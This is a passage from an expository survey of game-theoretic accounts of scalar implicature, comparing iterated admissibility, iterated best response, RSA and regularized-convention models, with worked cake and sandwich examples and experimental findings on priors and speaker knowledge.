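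Brandenburger and colleagues replace common knowledge of rationality with a notion they call assumption. Roughly, Mary assumes that Kay is rational if she considers the possibilities in which Kay is rational infinitely more likely than those in which Kay is not. The strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion are exactly those that players can choose if they are rational and assume each other's rationality to m levels. The theorem requires a rich setting, in which neither player has ruled out in advance any beliefs the other might hold.

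The theorem is limited because no player can satisfy the assumption at all levels at once in the natural model that contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Catonini and De Vito propose a related condition, cautious belief, which players can satisfy at every level and which also leads to iterated admissibility. Halpern and Pass answer Samuelson's worry by formalising the idea that the other players' rationality is all that a player knows about them. Rothschild's argument hardly needs either repair, since the cake game requires only three rounds of deletion, and therefore two levels of assumption, and the scale with "most" requires four rounds.

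The condition about a rich setting matters because, if custom or history has narrowed the beliefs that Mary and Kay consider possible, common assumption of rationality leads to what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set, and a game can have several. Apart from a technical clause about equivalent strategies, which makes no difference here, a single pair of strategies forms such a set if it is a Nash equilibrium and neither strategy is weakly dominated in the whole game.

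The pooling equilibrium passes this test at p = 0.3. Always saying "some" would serve Mary better than the Gricean plan if Kay swapped the meanings of the two words, so the Gricean plan does not dominate it in the whole game. Always guessing "all" is Kay's best plan if Mary rarely says "all". Mary and Kay could therefore be rational, assume each other's rationality at every level, and still use "some" to convey that the cake is gone. This can happen if their shared background rules out a rational Kay who takes "some" to mean "not all".

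Iterated admissibility excludes this outcome because it requires each player to allow for every rational way the other might play. This is a modest requirement for English speakers, for whom the Gricean reading is the most obvious one. But it means that Rothschild's conclusion depends on the players being open-minded about what a rational partner might believe, as well as on the truth constraint and shared rationality.

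### Sellers who disclose evidence

Rothschild wants an account of implicature that also explains behaviour without language, and he takes a test case from the economics of disclosure. In a model that goes back to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), a seller knows whether an asset has a low, middle or high value. The seller can release strong evidence only if the value is high, weaker evidence if it is middle or high, or nothing at all. The buyer then makes a low, middle or high bid. In Rothschild's version, the seller gets 0 for a low bid, 1 for a middle bid and 2 for a high bid, whatever the asset is worth. The buyer gets 2 if the bid matches the value, 1 if it is one level off and 0 if it is two levels off.

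The strong evidence works like "all", the weaker evidence like "most" and silence like "some". A seller with a high-value asset gets the best possible bid by releasing the strong evidence. The buyer can therefore take the weaker evidence to indicate a middle value, which gives a seller with a middle-value asset a reason to release it. The buyer can then infer from silence that the value is low. Economists call this result the full-disclosure theorem.

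Equilibrium gives the same answer here because the seller wants the buyer to overestimate the value. Suppose that sellers of high-value assets released only the weaker evidence and all other sellers stayed silent. A seller with a middle-value asset would then also release the weaker evidence, to make the buyer think the asset had a high value, so this is not an equilibrium.

Rothschild then considers a manager who is selling a company and wants the buyer to pay as much as possible up to its real value, but considers overpayment the worst outcome. The arrangement that failed before is now a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The manager of a high-value company already gets the best possible bid by releasing the weaker evidence, while the manager of a middle-value company stays silent because that evidence would lead the buyer to overpay. Iterated weak dominance still predicts full disclosure, whatever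 the buyer initially thinks the company is worth, because releasing the strong evidence is certain to secure the right bid for a high-value company and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Rothschild believes that people would disclose everything in both cases, and that a good theory should explain both in the same way. His evidence for the second case is only a judgement about what people would do. The cases also differ in where the truth constraint comes from. The facts impose it on the seller, who can't release strong evidence without having any, but Mary can say "all" even if she left some cake, so she and Kay have to assume the constraint.

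### Pavan and Franke

Sascia Pavan reached the same solution independently in *Scalar implicatures and iterated admissibility*, which also appeared in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both accounts limit speakers and hearers to strategies that respect literal meaning and then apply iterated admissibility. Pavan presents the procedure as a refinement of Nash equilibrium, whereas Rothschild uses it to avoid relying on equilibrium. Pavan also found that the procedure needs an additional assumption to derive some scalar implicatures.

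Franke replied in 2014 in the same journal, *Linguistics and Philosophy*. He accepted that the procedure might approximate how people reason about implicatures, and offered to strengthen Pavan's case by explaining what the players would have to believe for it to do so, a question that Brandenburger and colleagues tried to answer for games in general. Pavan responded in the same volume with *Rationality in game-theoretic pragmatics* (2014). So they do not disagree about whether iterated admissibility can take a hearer from "some" to "not all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both replies for discussion of a different kind of inference, which the procedure does not explain by itself.

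Horn's division of pragmatic labour is the tendency to describe ordinary situations with ordinary expressions and unusual situations with unusual ones. "John killed the sheriff" suggests a straightforward killing, while "John caused the sheriff to die" suggests something more roundabout, perhaps an accident. Suppose the two sentences are literally true in the same situations and the longer one takes slightly more effort. One equilibrium then matches Horn's pattern, but in another, speakers use the short sentence for the unusual death and the long one for the ordinary killing.

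The second equilibrium is less efficient, but it is strict as long as the extra effort is small compared with the benefit of being understood. Deletion therefore cannot remove it, for the same reason it could not remove the mirror-image system from Lewis's game. Franke's step-by-step approach predicts Horn's pattern in some cases, but only with a further assumption about which alternatives come to the hearer's mind.

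A defender of iterated admissibility can reply that one method need not explain every implicature. Rothschild says this about free-choice inferences, such as the one from "you may have cake or fruit" to "you may have either", because experiments suggest that they do not behave like ordinary scalar implicatures. The reply is reasonable, but it limits what one can claim for the procedure. Iterated admissibility derives "not all" because "some" and "all" have different literal meanings, and it explains much less when the speaker's alternatives are true in exactly the same situations.

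## Reasoning outward from a literal speaker

Deleting weakly dominated strategies leads to the "not all" inference only if Mary cannot say "all" falsely. The iterated best response (IBR) model lets her say either word whatever she ate, and uses literal meaning only as the starting point for the players' reasoning. Each later step is a best reply to the step before, and the reasoning ends when the replies stop changing.

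### Iterated best response with "some" and "all"

Franke's *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (2011) applies a simplified version of the model to sentences such as "Some of my friends are metalheads". In the cake case, with the two types of Mary equally likely, the simplified model works as follows.

0. The literal Mary says "some" if she left some cake. If she finished it, both words are true, so she tosses a coin.
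1. Kay works out her best reply to the literal Mary. "All" can only mean that the cake is gone. "Some" comes from a Mary who left cake with probability 0.5, and from a Mary who finished it with probability 0.25, so Kay's credence that there is cake left is 2/3. She guesses that there is.
2. Mary works out her best reply to that Kay. If she finished the cake, "some" would now mislead Kay, so she says "all". If she left some, she says "some".
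3. Kay's best reply to that Mary is the same as in step 1, and nothing changes from here on.

The players have arrived at the Gricean strategies because a Mary who left some cake has one true word available, while a Mary who finished it has two and so uses each less often. Franke turns this into a rule that avoids calculating probabilities when all types are equally likely. Among the types that send a message, the hearer picks the one that sends the fewest different messages.

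The reasoning can also start from a Kay who interprets words literally and so has no reason to prefer either guess when she hears "some". If Mary finished the cake, "some" gives her an even chance of being understood and "all" makes it certain, so she says "all". Kay then takes "some" to mean "not all". Franke checks both starting points because he knows of no good reason to ignore either. He proves that in finite games of this kind the reasoning always converges to a Nash equilibrium, though the two starting points may lead to different ones.

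Longer scales take no more steps of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a party attended by between one and four children, where each number word literally means "at least" that many. A literal hearer picks at random among the numbers that fit the word he hears. If three children came, "one" gives him a 1/4 chance of picking three, "two" a 1/3 chance, "three" a 1/2 chance and "four" no chance. So the speaker says "three" only when exactly three came, and the next hearer takes it to mean exactly three. With ten possible numbers, the argument still needs only this one speaker and one further hearer, whereas iterated weak dominance may need nineteen rounds.

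### Hearers who can play safe

Jäger and Christian Ebert start from a credulous hearer. In their example, Robin wants to know whether all the girls were at a party or only some. He can act as if all were there, act as if only some were, or take a third option and play safe. He and Sally, who knows the answer, each get 10 if he acts on the truth, 9 if he plays safe and 0 if he acts on the wrong guess. Sally can say "all", "some" or "some but not all", but the last reduces her payoff by 2 because it is longer.

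Robin thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If he takes "some" literally, he chooses the safe option, because a guess would be worth only 5 on average. If all the girls came, Sally says "all" and gets 10. If only some came, "some but not all" would give her 10 − 2 = 8 and plain "some" gives her 9, so she says "some". Robin can work this out, so he takes "some" to mean "not all", and Sally's payoff for saying it rises to 10.

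The safe option makes the result less sensitive to the prior. A literal Robin who hears "some" plays safe unless he is more than 90 per cent sure of one of the possibilities, so "not all" still follows when the prior probability of "all" is 0.8. If that probability is above 0.9, he acts as if all the girls came. Sally therefore uses the longer "some but not all" when only some did, and plain "some" comes to convey "all".

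Jäger and Ebert are more concerned about the payoffs. If playing safe is worth only 6, Sally prefers the long message, and "some" drops out of use. To solve this, they suppose that Robin does not know which payoffs apply. If he hears "some", he reasons that the payoffs must be the ones under which Sally would use it, and that only some of the girls came. Once "some" conveys "not all" under one set of payoffs, Sally can use it instead of the long message under the other set as well.

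The reasoning never settles when the players' interests are opposed, as Alice's and Bob's were over the coin. In Jäger and Ebert's example, Rasmus wants to cook Sally's curry the way she does not like it. If he believes what she says about her taste, she should lie, but once he expects lies, she should tell the truth, and the cycle repeats.

The optimal answer model of Anton Benz and Robert van Rooij stops after two steps of reasoning. The speaker chooses her message as if the hearer would simply add its literal meaning to what he believes, and the hearer interprets it assuming that she knows the facts and chose this way. In the draft on The Grice Club, Rothschild treats this model as a version of IBR presented differently and raises much the same objections to both.

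### When Mary rarely leaves any cake

The first of these objections concerns the prior. Let p again be the probability that Mary left some cake. When Kay hears "some" from the literal Mary, her credence that there is cake left is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

This is more than one half only if p is more than 1/3. If p is less than 1/3, Kay's best guess on hearing "some" is that the cake is gone, so the reasoning does not produce the implicature.

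Rothschild uses p = 0.1. When Kay hears "some", her credence that Mary left some cake is then 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, so she guesses that Mary finished the cake whichever word she hears. Mary's choice of word at step 2 therefore cannot change Kay's guess. In his 2011 version, Franke assumes that players who are otherwise indifferent keep to the literal meaning of words, so Mary goes on speaking as the literal Mary did, and Kay goes on guessing that the cake is gone. This is one of the coin-tossing equilibria of the some/all game. If Mary instead chooses at random from both words, Kay learns nothing and still guesses that the cake is gone.

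So IBR does a little better than equilibrium alone, which singles out the Gricean strategies only if the truth constraint holds and p is above one half. But IBR does worse than iterated weak dominance, which singles them out for every p between 0 and 1.

The optimal answer model needs an even higher prior if Kay has to make an all-or-nothing guess. If she takes "some" literally, her credence stays at p, so she guesses that the cake is gone whenever p is below one half. Mary then has no reason to prefer "all" if she finished the cake. Rothschild points out that many derivations in this model avoid the problem by letting the payoffs rise with the hearer's credence in the truth. As in the equilibrium account, if Mary finished the cake, she then has a reason to say "all" for any p above 0. But Rothschild says this is another substantive assumption, which weak dominance does not need.

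### A speaker who usually chooses well

The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, replaces best replies with probabilities. The basic version, as set out in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022), has three parts, where t is the speaker's type, m is the message and L(m) is its literal meaning.

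- **Literal listener:** L₀(t | m) ∝ P(t) if t ∈ L(m), and 0 otherwise.
- **Speaker:** S₁(m | t) ∝ exp(λ × [log L₀(t | m) − c(m)]).
- **Pragmatic listener:** L₁(t | m) ∝ P(t) × S₁(m | t).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values in each line have to be scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener rules out the types for which the message is false and otherwise keeps the prior. The speaker favours messages that make the literal listener confident of the truth and have a low production cost c(m). The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly she favours them, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the best message. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. The speaker never sends a false message, because it would make the literal listener give the truth a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Basic RSA therefore contains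 the truth constraint.

Set λ to 1 and the costs to 0, so that Mary chooses each word in proportion to the credence it would give a literal Kay in the truth. Suppose that p is one half and Mary finished the cake. "All" would make a literal Kay certain of this and "some" would leave her at 1/2, so Mary says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. If she left some cake, she always says "some". When the pragmatic Kay hears "some", her credence that there is cake left is

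0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4.

Now let p be 0.1. A literal Kay who hears "some" is 90 per cent sure that Mary finished the cake, so if Mary did finish it, she says "some" with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. When the pragmatic Kay hears "some", her credence that there is cake left is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.47), or about 0.19. For any prior p, this credence equals 1 − (1 − p)².

A higher λ strengthens the inference, but much more slowly when p is low. The table gives Kay's credence in "not all" after she hears "some".

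| Prior p | λ close to 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The first column is Kay's reply to the literal Mary in IBR, since a speaker with λ close to 0 picks at random among true messages. As λ goes to infinity, Kay's credence goes to 1 for every p above 0. The trouble with low priors therefore comes from Mary's mistakes. Further rounds of reasoning hardly help. With p = 0.1 and λ = 1, adding a second speaker and listener raises Kay's credence only from 0.19 to 0.20.

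In *RSA models of scalar implicature*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises doubts about λ, which researchers usually set to whatever value fits people's behaviour. Multiplying all of a speaker's payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so the fitted value is meaningful only if we already know how much people care about being understood, and on what scale.

He also doubts that one value of λ can cover every case. Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of three shapes, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a single word. "Blue" suggests the blue square, since "circle" would have picked out the blue circle. With λ = 1 and equal priors, RSA gives the blue square 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. Schwarz finds this about right, because he would not be surprised to hear someone call the circle "blue". But it would be very odd to say "some students passed" knowing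 that all did. He suggests that a separate part of the mind handles familiar inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", with a higher λ, more rounds of reasoning and perhaps a neutral prior that ignores what the hearer expects.

### Does Kay choose an interpretation?

In *RSA vs IBR*, Schwarz criticizes step 1 of the IBR argument. With equal priors, Kay hears "some" and becomes 2/3 confident that there is cake left. IBR then has her interpret "some" as "not all". Schwarz asks what kind of act this is supposed to be. Someone who is 2/3 confident of a claim would bet on it at good odds but not at bad ones, and she would not treat it as settled or as agreed between herself and the speaker. It is also unclear why Mary, in step 2, should care about such a choice.

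Schwarz's remedy is to leave Kay with her credences. Mary then wants to make Kay as confident of the truth as possible. If Mary finished the cake, "some" would leave Kay only 1/3 confident of it and "all" would make her certain, so Mary says "all". At the next stage, Kay can be sure that "some" means "not all". The players reach the same result as in IBR, one stage later. He suspects that the same conversion works for every IBR model.

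The conversion also removes the dependence on the prior, provided Mary makes no mistakes. With p = 0.1, "some" leaves Kay only about 82 per cent sure that the cake is gone, so "all" is still better.

Franke could answer that hearers often do have to act. If Kay must decide whether to buy another cake, her step 1 "choice" is simply the better bet. IBR explains that choice well, but the choice is fragile because it depends on the prior: Kay will ignore "some" when p is below 1/3. When she only wants to know how much Mary ate, the account in which she makes no choice is more robust.

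### Rothschild's charges and Franke's answers

Rothschild thinks that IBR and the optimal answer model do not show scalar implicatures to be rational inferences. His main complaint is that they use special chains of reasoning, which begin with a Mary whom Kay has no reason to expect, as reasoning from an old equilibrium would. One could excuse this if the chain were a shortcut to a conclusion that fully rational players would also reach. Rothschild denies that it is, because literal meaning enters these models only as the starting point of the chain, so without the chain the players have nothing to reason from. His point about the flexibility of game theory also applies here, since it is no surprise that some chain of reasoning leads to the Gricean strategies.

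Franke calls it "ludicrous" to think that people run through the steps whenever they hear "some". He means the model to describe an idealised ability. He also stresses where the chain ends, since players who believe in each other's rationality could play the strategies it settles on. This seems a fair defence of the end point. With equal priors, the Mary and Kay of step 3 have true beliefs about each other and no reason to change. But in a game without the truth constraint, the same is true of the mirror-image system in which "some" conveys "all". IBR arrives at the English-like system because of where the reasoning starts, and Rothschild finds that starting point unjustified.

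Franke draws on experiments in behavioural economics, which found that people playing an unfamiliar game mostly reason one or two steps out from some obvious way of playing, and learn to go further with practice. Kay needs only step 1 to reach "not all", so the model requires no more reasoning than these experiments suggest hearers can do. However, the experiments don't settle which starting point to choose.

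The outcome can depend on the exact starting point. Suppose p is 0.1 and the chain starts from a literal Kay. If she picks at random among the situations in which a sentence is true, a Mary who finished the cake has only an even chance of being understood when she says "some". Mary therefore says "all", and the Gricean strategies follow. If the literal Kay instead makes her best guess from the prior, she takes "some" to mean that the cake is gone, and the Gricean strategies never emerge. Both are reasonable models of a naive hearer, and the idea of literal meaning doesn't favour either.

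Rothschild's remaining objection is to the dependence on priors, and Franke has answered it in several ways. In the 2011 paper he usually makes all types equally likely, because he thinks hearers often have no relevant bias. He also cites work by Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous arguing that beliefs about what is likely often do not seem to affect these inferences. Earlier he had suggested that the probabilities in his models are simplified stand-ins for the associations that words call up, not beliefs about the world. Rothschild replies that this moves the model away from a rational reconstruction and towards a psychological theory of meaning. Franke's suggestion is also close to Schwarz's proposal of neutral priors.

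Franke's other answer is that players always give a small probability to every strategy their partner could play. Rothschild agrees that this works. But this assumption is almost the same as the open-mindedness that supports iterated weak dominance, so a defender who adopts it has less need for the literal starting point.

Rothschild concludes that these models are strong empirical hypotheses about how people work out implicatures, and that they should cover more cases than the ordinary Gricean account to be credible. IBR does derive some inferences that weak dominance does not, such as free choice.

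### Equilibria that stay close to ordinary meaning

A more recent model keeps the pull of ordinary meaning but gives up the chain. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, object that in IBR and RSA the answer depends on running a particular procedure from a particular starting point. They prefer to state what speakers and listeners are trying to achieve. Each player wants communication to succeed and also wants to stay close to a default semantics, meaning the way people would use and understand the words without any special context. For a player with strategy s and default d, the quantity to maximise is

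EU − μ × D(s ‖ d),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and μ is the weight on staying close to the default. With a very large μ, players hardly leave the default. With μ near zero, they are free to adopt any code that works, as in Lewis's games.

This resembles a penalty for lying. If the default assigns zero probability to Mary saying "all" when she left some cake, the penalty for saying it then is infinite, and the model contains the truth constraint. The penalty is finite if the default assigns this a small probability.

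Jacob and colleagues find the equilibria with a learning algorithm first used for board games such as Diplomacy. Its strategies earn the players almost as much as they could have earned with hindsight, and stay within a distance of the default that shrinks as μ grows. The calculations closely resemble those of RSA, except that players average over earlier rounds and keep some weight on the default. With the words "none", "some" and "all", and a default in which "some" fits both "some but not all" and "all", the model yields the implicature "not all". It also yields Horn's pattern, in which longer expressions go with unusual situations, without the additions that RSA needs.

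The cake game with p = 0.1 shows how this affects the problem of priors. Suppose that by default "some" fits both types equally well, and a Mary who finished the cake is equally likely to use either word. If μ is 0.1 for both players, then in equilibrium Kay assigns "not all" a probability of about 0.73 after hearing "some", compared with 0.19 in RSA with λ = 1. If μ is 1, this falls to about 0.43. The model does better than RSA here mainly because Kay's default interpretation of "some" does not depend on the prior.

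The approach addresses part of Rothschild's complaint, since nobody has to imagine a partner less sophisticated than herself. But it needs a reason why people should value closeness to the default for its own sake, and a value for μ. Jacob and colleagues say that the default need not be literal meaning and can represent what people generally expect of one another's usage. But if people generally use "some" to convey "not all", such a default would contain the implicature from the start.

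### Tests in reference games

Most experiments on these models use reference games like the one with the three shapes, in which a speaker refers to one of a few objects and a listener works out which one. Jacob and colleagues compare several models with data that Michael Frank published in 2016. Frank ran four such games and asked people how likely a given word was to refer to each object. Jacob and colleagues also use a larger set of data from 948 games, containing 46,994 utterances, in which players described one of three colours. With this data, they measure how often a model identifies the colour that the human speaker meant.

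| Model | Correlation with people's judgments, four games together | Colours identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.74 | 83.3% |
| Best reply to a literal partner | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| RSA | 0.95 | 83.4% |
| Regularized Conventions | 0.96 | 83.6% |

In Frank's games, adding one step of reasoning about the other player brings the models much closer to what people say, and allowing degrees of confidence brings them closer still. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much, especially since each model used its best parameter settings. The four games also differ in how well they distinguish the models. In one, every model has a correlation of 0.95, and in another, the literal listener does as well as RSA, at 0.98.

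With the colours, reasoning about the speaker adds almost nothing. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because even their literal listener takes all three colours as input before it picks one. This listener is also a neural network trained on human descriptions, so it may already have learned much of what people convey with colour words beyond their dictionary meanings.

A good fit to listeners' judgments does not show that listeners reason as RSA describes. Cremers and colleagues report that when Les Sikos and co-workers repeated Frank and Goodman's original experiment in 2021, listeners' interpretations did not match how speakers chose their words. The games also have little direct connection to "some" and "all". They test whether people reason about why a speaker chose one word over another in an unfamiliar context, which according to Schwarz is a different and more laborious process.

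### Tests of the effect of priors

Rothschild's objection about priors can be tested by asking people whether "some" still conveys "not all" when something was very likely to be true of every member of a group. Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman tried this in 2015 with cases such as marbles thrown into a lake, where one expects that if any sink, they all will. They asked one group of people how many marbles would sink, and asked another group the same question after telling them that some of the marbles sank. The prior made only a small difference, and people overwhelmingly took "some" to mean "some but not all". Basic RSA assigned far too high a probability to all the marbles having sunk.

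Degen and co-workers repaired the model by letting the listener doubt the speaker's assumptions. Someone who hears that some of the marbles sank may decide that the speaker has unusual marbles in mind, and switch to a more even prior. This "wonky world" model fits the data much better. But at its best fit, listeners give a probability of about one half to the world being odd, while the people who reported the priors must have ignored this possibility altogether. Cremers and colleagues find this implausible, and suggest that the probability may only measure how far people set aside what they know, a familiar error called base-rate neglect.

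Cremers and colleagues then ran their own test on a case in which RSA makes a more striking mistake. Alex, a restaurant customer, buys either just a sandwich or a sandwich and a soup. If she bought both, she can say "the sandwich and the soup" or the shorter "the sandwich". When everyone expects her to have both, the short answer already leaves a literal listener almost sure of the soup, so she has little reason to mention it. If she bought only the sandwich, the short answer would be badly misleading, so she has good reason to say "only the sandwich". In basic RSA, "the sandwich" can therefore convey that she bought soup as well. If the model applies a penalty of 0.5 for naming both items and 1 for ruling out the soup, this happens once the prior probability of soup is above about 0.62.

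They varied that probability by changing the price of a lunch deal, from one with free soup to one that saved only a dollar. Each participant read the prices and used a slider to rate how likely Alex was to add soup to her sandwich. About half then learned what Alex had ordered and typed what she would say. The others learned what she had said and used a second slider to rate how likely she was to have had soup too. After a comprehension check, 224 people remained in the first group and 222 in the second.

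- **Speakers:** All 72 participants who learned that Alex had bought both items mentioned the soup in some way. None typed only "the sandwich", however likely the soup had seemed.
- **Listeners:** After "the sandwich", people who had thought the soup likelier beforehand still thought it likelier. Every additional point on the first slider went with about half a point on the second, nearly eight times the effect that Degen and co-workers had found.
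- **No reversal:** Only 15 of 147 listeners thought the soup likelier after hearing "the sandwich" than before. These were mostly people who had thought it unlikely to begin with, when RSA predicts the opposite, so Cremers and colleagues put them down to error.

Listeners' interpretations also did not match speakers' behavior. No speaker used "the sandwich" for both items, so a listener who knew this should have ruled out the soup whatever its prior probability, but listeners did not. The size of the prior's effect varies across experiments, and Alexander Schreiber and Edgar Onea (2021) found that interpretations hardly varied with the prior at all. The new design may have encouraged an effect because participants could see their first answer while giving the second.

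The results fit neither account well. Basic RSA overstates the effect of the prior and predicts it in the wrong cases. Iterated weak dominance gives the prior no role when the players share the assumptions of the game, yet listeners' expectations did affect what they took Alex to mean. A defender of weak dominance could say that the listeners were unsure that Alex was giving a full list. That is plausible, but the model itself would then not explain the prior's influence.

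Cremers and colleagues also fitted nine versions of RSA to the data and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and on which lower scores are better. The basic model came last with 659. The wonky-world model tied for first with 492, alongside a model in which "the sandwich" is ambiguous between its literal meaning and "only the sandwich". The wonky-world model did well partly because it assumed that "the sandwich and the soup" takes less effort to say than "only the sandwich", although participants had typed answers of almost the same length for the two meanings. When the researchers made the effort equal, its score rose to 591, while the ambiguity model's rose only to 514. They take this as support for the view that grammar supplies the "only".

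The test only partly applies to the cake. "All" is as short as "some", so if Mary makes no mistakes, she never has a reason to say "some" when she finished the cake, and saving effort cannot produce the reversal that RSA predicts for the sandwich. But as RSA predicted, people who thought the soup likely were somewhat more inclined to write "just the sandwich" when that was all Alex had bought. By the same reasoning, if Mary nearly always finishes the cake but this time did not, she has good reason to say "some, but not all of it", a message that the some/all game leaves out.

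## What the speaker knows, wants and could have said

The some/all game assumes that Mary could not have said "some but not all", that she knows whether she finished the cake, and that she wants Kay to know. Kay's inference depends on all three assumptions.

### A speaker who may not know

Suppose instead that Mary watched some children eat the cake at a party. She tells Kay, "The children ate some of the cake." If Mary stayed until the end, she knows whether they finished it. If she went home early, she knows only that they ate some. So there are three speaker types: Mary knows that the children ate it all, she knows that they left some, or she does not know either way. Under the truth constraint, only the first type can say "all".

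Rothschild analyses a game like this in the draft on The Grice Club, with payoffs that rise with Kay's credence in the truth. As before, a Mary who knows that the cake is gone says "all", so Kay can rule out this type when she hears "some". Deletion stops there because the other two types have only one true sentence available. Kay therefore learns that Mary does not know that the children ate all of the cake, but not that Mary knows they left some.

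How confident Kay can be that there is cake left depends on k, the probability that Mary stayed until the end. Let p be the prior probability that the children left some, and suppose that Mary's departure had nothing to do with how much they ate. Kay's credence after hearing "some" is then

p / (1 − (1 − p)k).

| Probability that Mary knows (k) | Kay's credence in "not all", p = 0.7 | Kay's credence in "not all", p = 0.1 |
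|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The prior makes no difference when k is 1, which is Rothschild's original result, but it matters for any lower value. If the children nearly always finish the cake, a one-in-ten chance that Mary left early lowers Kay's credence from 1 to about one half. Rothschild objects to rival models because their predictions depend on the prior, but his own account avoids this only when Kay is sure that Mary knows.

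### From "does not know that all" to "knows that not all"

Hearers usually go on to draw the stronger conclusion. Gerald Gazdar (1979) built it into his rule for scalar implicatures, so that "some" directly conveyed the speaker's certainty that "all" was false. Scott Soames and Laurence Horn objected that Grice's maxims support only the weaker conclusion. Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, calls the weaker conclusion a primary implicature and the stronger one a secondary implicature. If Kψ means that the speaker is certain of ψ, the primary implicature is ¬Kψ and the secondary one is K¬ψ. The competence assumption, which leads from the first to the second, is that the speaker is certain whether ψ is true (Kψ ∨ K¬ψ).

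The simplest assumption, that speakers know everything relevant, is too strong for sentences with "or". "Kai had peas or broccoli last night" suggests that the speaker does not know which vegetable Kai had, but does know that Kai did not have both.

Sauerland derives this pattern by letting the speaker's alternatives include "Kai had peas", "Kai had broccoli" and "Kai had peas and broccoli". Each gives the primary implicature that the speaker is not certain of it. The hearer then adds a secondary implicature, that the speaker is certain an alternative is false, only if it is consistent with the sentence and all the primary implicatures. If the speaker were certain that Kai had no peas, she would have to be certain that he had broccoli, which contradicts a primary implicature. The same reasoning blocks the inference that she is certain he had no broccoli. But she can consistently be certain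 that he did not have both, so the hearer draws this inference.

Sauerland also explains why the secondary implicature gives way in a conflict. Believing the sentence requires only that the speaker is truthful. Primary implicatures also require that she follows the other maxims, and secondary implicatures require the premise about her knowledge as well. Hearers can therefore assume that she knows about a particular alternative until something she says suggests otherwise, without deciding once and for all whether she is an expert.

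### Laura's letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested whether hearers keep track of what a speaker knows. In one story, Laura receives three letters at work, where letters almost always contain checks. She says that she has looked at two of the three and that some of the letters have checks inside. Fifty people recruited online read stories like this and divided $100 among the possible totals, from none to three, according to how likely they thought each was. Each participant judged a speaker who had looked at one object, another who had looked at two and a third who had looked at all three.

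When the speaker had looked at all three objects, participants bet far less on three than on two, drawing the usual inference from "some" to "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet significantly more on two than on three.

Even when the speaker said that she had looked at only one object, participants bet an average of $27 that she knew the exact total, and this rose to $35 when she had looked at two. The main analysis left out people who bet less than $70 that she did not know the total, which removed 18 of the 50 answers in the one-object condition and 21 of 50 in the two-object condition. A second analysis kept everyone and used each person's own bets about the speaker's knowledge. The correlation between average judgments and the researchers' RSA model was 0.96 in the main analysis and 0.95 in the second.

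In the model, the speaker averages over the situations she considers possible. If Laura has found checks in two letters and has not looked at the third, "all" might be false, so she cannot say it. Her "some" therefore gives no reason to think the third letter has no check. With the best-fitting settings, the model's probability that all three letters have checks is about 0.38 if she has looked at one letter, 0.28 if she has looked at two, and 0.01 if she has looked at all three.

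Iterated weak dominance predicts the same broad pattern, since a speaker who cannot truthfully say "all" has not chosen "some" over it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hearers reason about the speaker's knowledge than that they reason as RSA describes. Goodman and Stuhlmüller use it mainly to argue against theories in which a separate language faculty produces "not all" without using what the hearer knows about the speaker. They concede that such theories could let the speaker's ignorance affect the result. But it is hard to see why hearers would drop "not all" so easily if it were part of the literal meaning of "some".

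A second experiment, with 50 more participants, used number words. If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one of them has a check, she would presumably have said "two" if both did. The letter she has not seen could still have a check. Participants bet more on a total of one than on three, but not more on one than on two. Goodman and Stuhlmüller take this to support the view that "one" literally means "at least one". However, a hearer would reach the same totals if "one" meant exactly one of the letters Laura had looked at.

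### When "some but not all" is available

Mary ate the cake herself and knows how much she ate. If she can say "some but not all" as well as "some" and "all", Mary has a sentence that Kay cannot misunderstand whether she finished the cake or left some. The case for Mary saying "some but not all" if she left some is then as good as the case for saying "all" if she finished it. So when Kay hears "some", she has as much reason to infer "all" as "not all". Rothschild's example of John and the students raised the same difficulty for Quantity. Linguists call it the symmetry problem, and it goes back to work by Anthony Kroch in 1972.

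Deletion does not help. If both types of Mary drop "some" in the same round, nobody uses the word. If the Mary who finished the cake drops it first, "some" comes to mean "some but not all". If the other Mary drops it first, it comes to mean "all". The order of deletion decides what "some" means but does not affect the payoff, which is 1 in all three cases. Rothschild concludes that a well-informed speaker in this game should never say "some" by itself, although well-informed people do so constantly.

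### Charging for the longer phrase

A common remedy is to lower the payoff slightly when the speaker uses the longer phrase. In Rothschild's version, both players get 0.9 when Mary successfully uses "some but not all", and 1 when she successfully uses "some" or "all". Once Kay has deleted the plans in which she misunderstands "all" or the long phrase, the expected payoffs are as follows, where p is now the prior probability that Mary left some cake.

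| If she left some, Mary says | If she finished it, Mary says | Kay takes "some" as some but not all | Kay takes "some" as all |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some" | "all" | 1 | 1 − p |
| "some but not all" | "all" | 1 − 0.1p | 1 − 0.1p |
| "some" | "some" | p | 1 − p |
| "some but not all" | "some" | 0.9p | 1 − 0.1p |

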